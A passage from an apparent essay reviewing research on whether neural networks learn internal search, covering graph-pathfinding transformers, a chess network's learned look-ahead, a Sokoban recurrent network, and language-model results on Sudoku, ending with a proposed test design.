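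Difficulty is measured by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network must explore to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. If every wrong branch ends after one step, a lookahead of one is enough even when the goal is far away.

The network's performance depended on which graphs it was trained on. Random graphs nearly always have a lookahead of one or two, and a network trained on them did badly even at lookaheads it had occasionally seen, such as five. The researchers then generated training graphs with lookaheads spread evenly up to 20, and removed the features that would let a network guess the answer without searching. After training on 883 million of these examples, a six-layer network was almost perfect on all the test sets, which had graphs of up to 41 points.

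To find out how the network worked, the researchers changed its attention weights one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. From this they reconstructed the computation for 2,000 inputs. For each point, the network stores a set of points reachable from it. If point 1 can reach 3, and 3 can reach 5, the next layer adds 5 to the set for point 1. The sets can double in size at every layer, so six layers could in principle cover 64 points. The researchers found this method in almost all the examples they analysed, but not in an untrained network.

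By the four conditions, this is good evidence of internal search. The network represents all the branches, computes where they lead, and chooses a branch because the goal lies on it. It does this for every point at once, without trying paths one by one. The fourth condition holds only slightly, because a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer. Saparov and colleagues attribute this limit to the network not always merging the largest sets available, which the training graphs never required.

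The doubling trick also limits what we can conclude about Sudoku from the result. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that the number of layers needed to determine which nodes are connected grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for unit propagation, where one forced value may depend on several earlier ones, and most theorists doubt that one exists. Working out all the consequences of a guess in a few layers is therefore probably much harder than finding a path.

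With eight layers, the share of 14 training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of 31 points, networks with more weights didn't consistently need less training.

Writing out the steps helped less than one might expect. In one version, the network was given the path of a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before going back, and had to predict the next point visited. Three layers were enough at every size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total. Each step of the search is simple, but the network has to find the relevant connections in a list that grows with the graph.

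### Chess and Sokoban

Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The strong chess program Leela Chess Zero is a partial test of this idea. Its network proposes moves in one forward pass and was trained to predict which moves a tree search would favour. Much like the backdoor network, it was therefore trained on the results of a search but not its steps.

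Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that a chess-playing network represents moves it hasn't yet made. Changing its activations on the squares of those future moves disrupted its choice of the current move far more than changing them on most other squares did. Some attention heads carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network had found one clearly best line, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

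This result meets more of the conditions than any result on Sudoku networks trained on solver steps. It is evidence that the network follows one good line a few moves deep, and weaker evidence that it compares several lines. Saparov and colleagues describe the result as a sign of shallow search.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play it by trial and error. A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next. They found that the network solved more levels when it had extra computing steps before moving. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) reproduced this and found that the network sometimes walked in circles at the start of hard levels, which gave it the same extra steps. They trained linear probes that predicted its later moves, and they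 could change its behavior by editing its memory along the directions the probes had found. The network had trained on 10×10 levels, but after they modified it to accept larger ones, it solved some of them.

In all of these cases, training rewarded good moves without specifying how the network should find them, which fits the account of traces above. A fairer test would be to train two Sudoku networks of the same design, one on full traces and the other only on the decisions that survived backtracking, and look for representations of future boards in both.

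### From 42 million weights to large language models

Giannoulis and colleagues' network has 42 million weights, as does Shah and colleagues'. Large language models have thousands of times more and train mostly on text that people wrote. Positive findings from small networks carry over to larger ones more easily than negative findings do. If a six-layer transformer can learn to search a graph, the design allows it, whereas a larger network may still succeed where a small one fails. Saparov and colleagues tested networks that are tiny by current standards, and they leave open that much larger ones might succeed.

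The training text matters at least as much as the size. Full solver traces include every step, but much human text, such as a proof or a news report, leaves out most of the thinking and the abandoned drafts. As Yudkowsky points out, a person may spend hours on a text that a language model has to predict with a fixed number of layers per token. Human text is thus closer to a trace with the reasoning removed, so the lack of internal search in a network trained on full traces is weak evidence about whether a language model searches internally.

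Early tests of language models on Sudoku gave no sign of search. In 2024, Shah and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro four solved examples and then a new puzzle, 3,000 times. Neither model solved any of the new puzzles, and they got about 10% of the cells right, no better than picking digits at random. In 2025, Giannoulis and colleagues tested five models on random puzzles, and all scored 0%. Three were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, including DeepSeek-R1, which spent more than eight minutes on each puzzle. The researchers report that these models couldn't revise their answers after a wrong inference, so they often ended with contradictory boards.

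Those results are now out of date. In 2026, Davis and colleagues found that leading models solve 44% to 68% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, which are harder on average than random ones. The models write their reasoning before they answer, so they can guess, reach a contradiction and backtrack in the text. The gain may come entirely from better search in the written reasoning, with no change in what one forward pass can do.

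Access to code makes a score even less informative about the network, because a model that can run programs only needs to write a short backtracking solver or pass the puzzle to an existing one. Sun and Meel's 9-billion-weight model answered 97% of its logic puzzles that way, without doing any of the solving itself.

A test for internal search in a large model would therefore have to disable code execution and limit how much the model writes. The test could use a Sudoku with no singles left, ask for one backdoor guess with no written reasoning beforehand, and then repeat the question with reasoning limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Accuracy without written reasoning, compared with the accuracy achievable from cues on the board alone, would measure what the forward pass contributes. The increase in accuracy as the token limit rises would show how much of the search takes place in the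 text.
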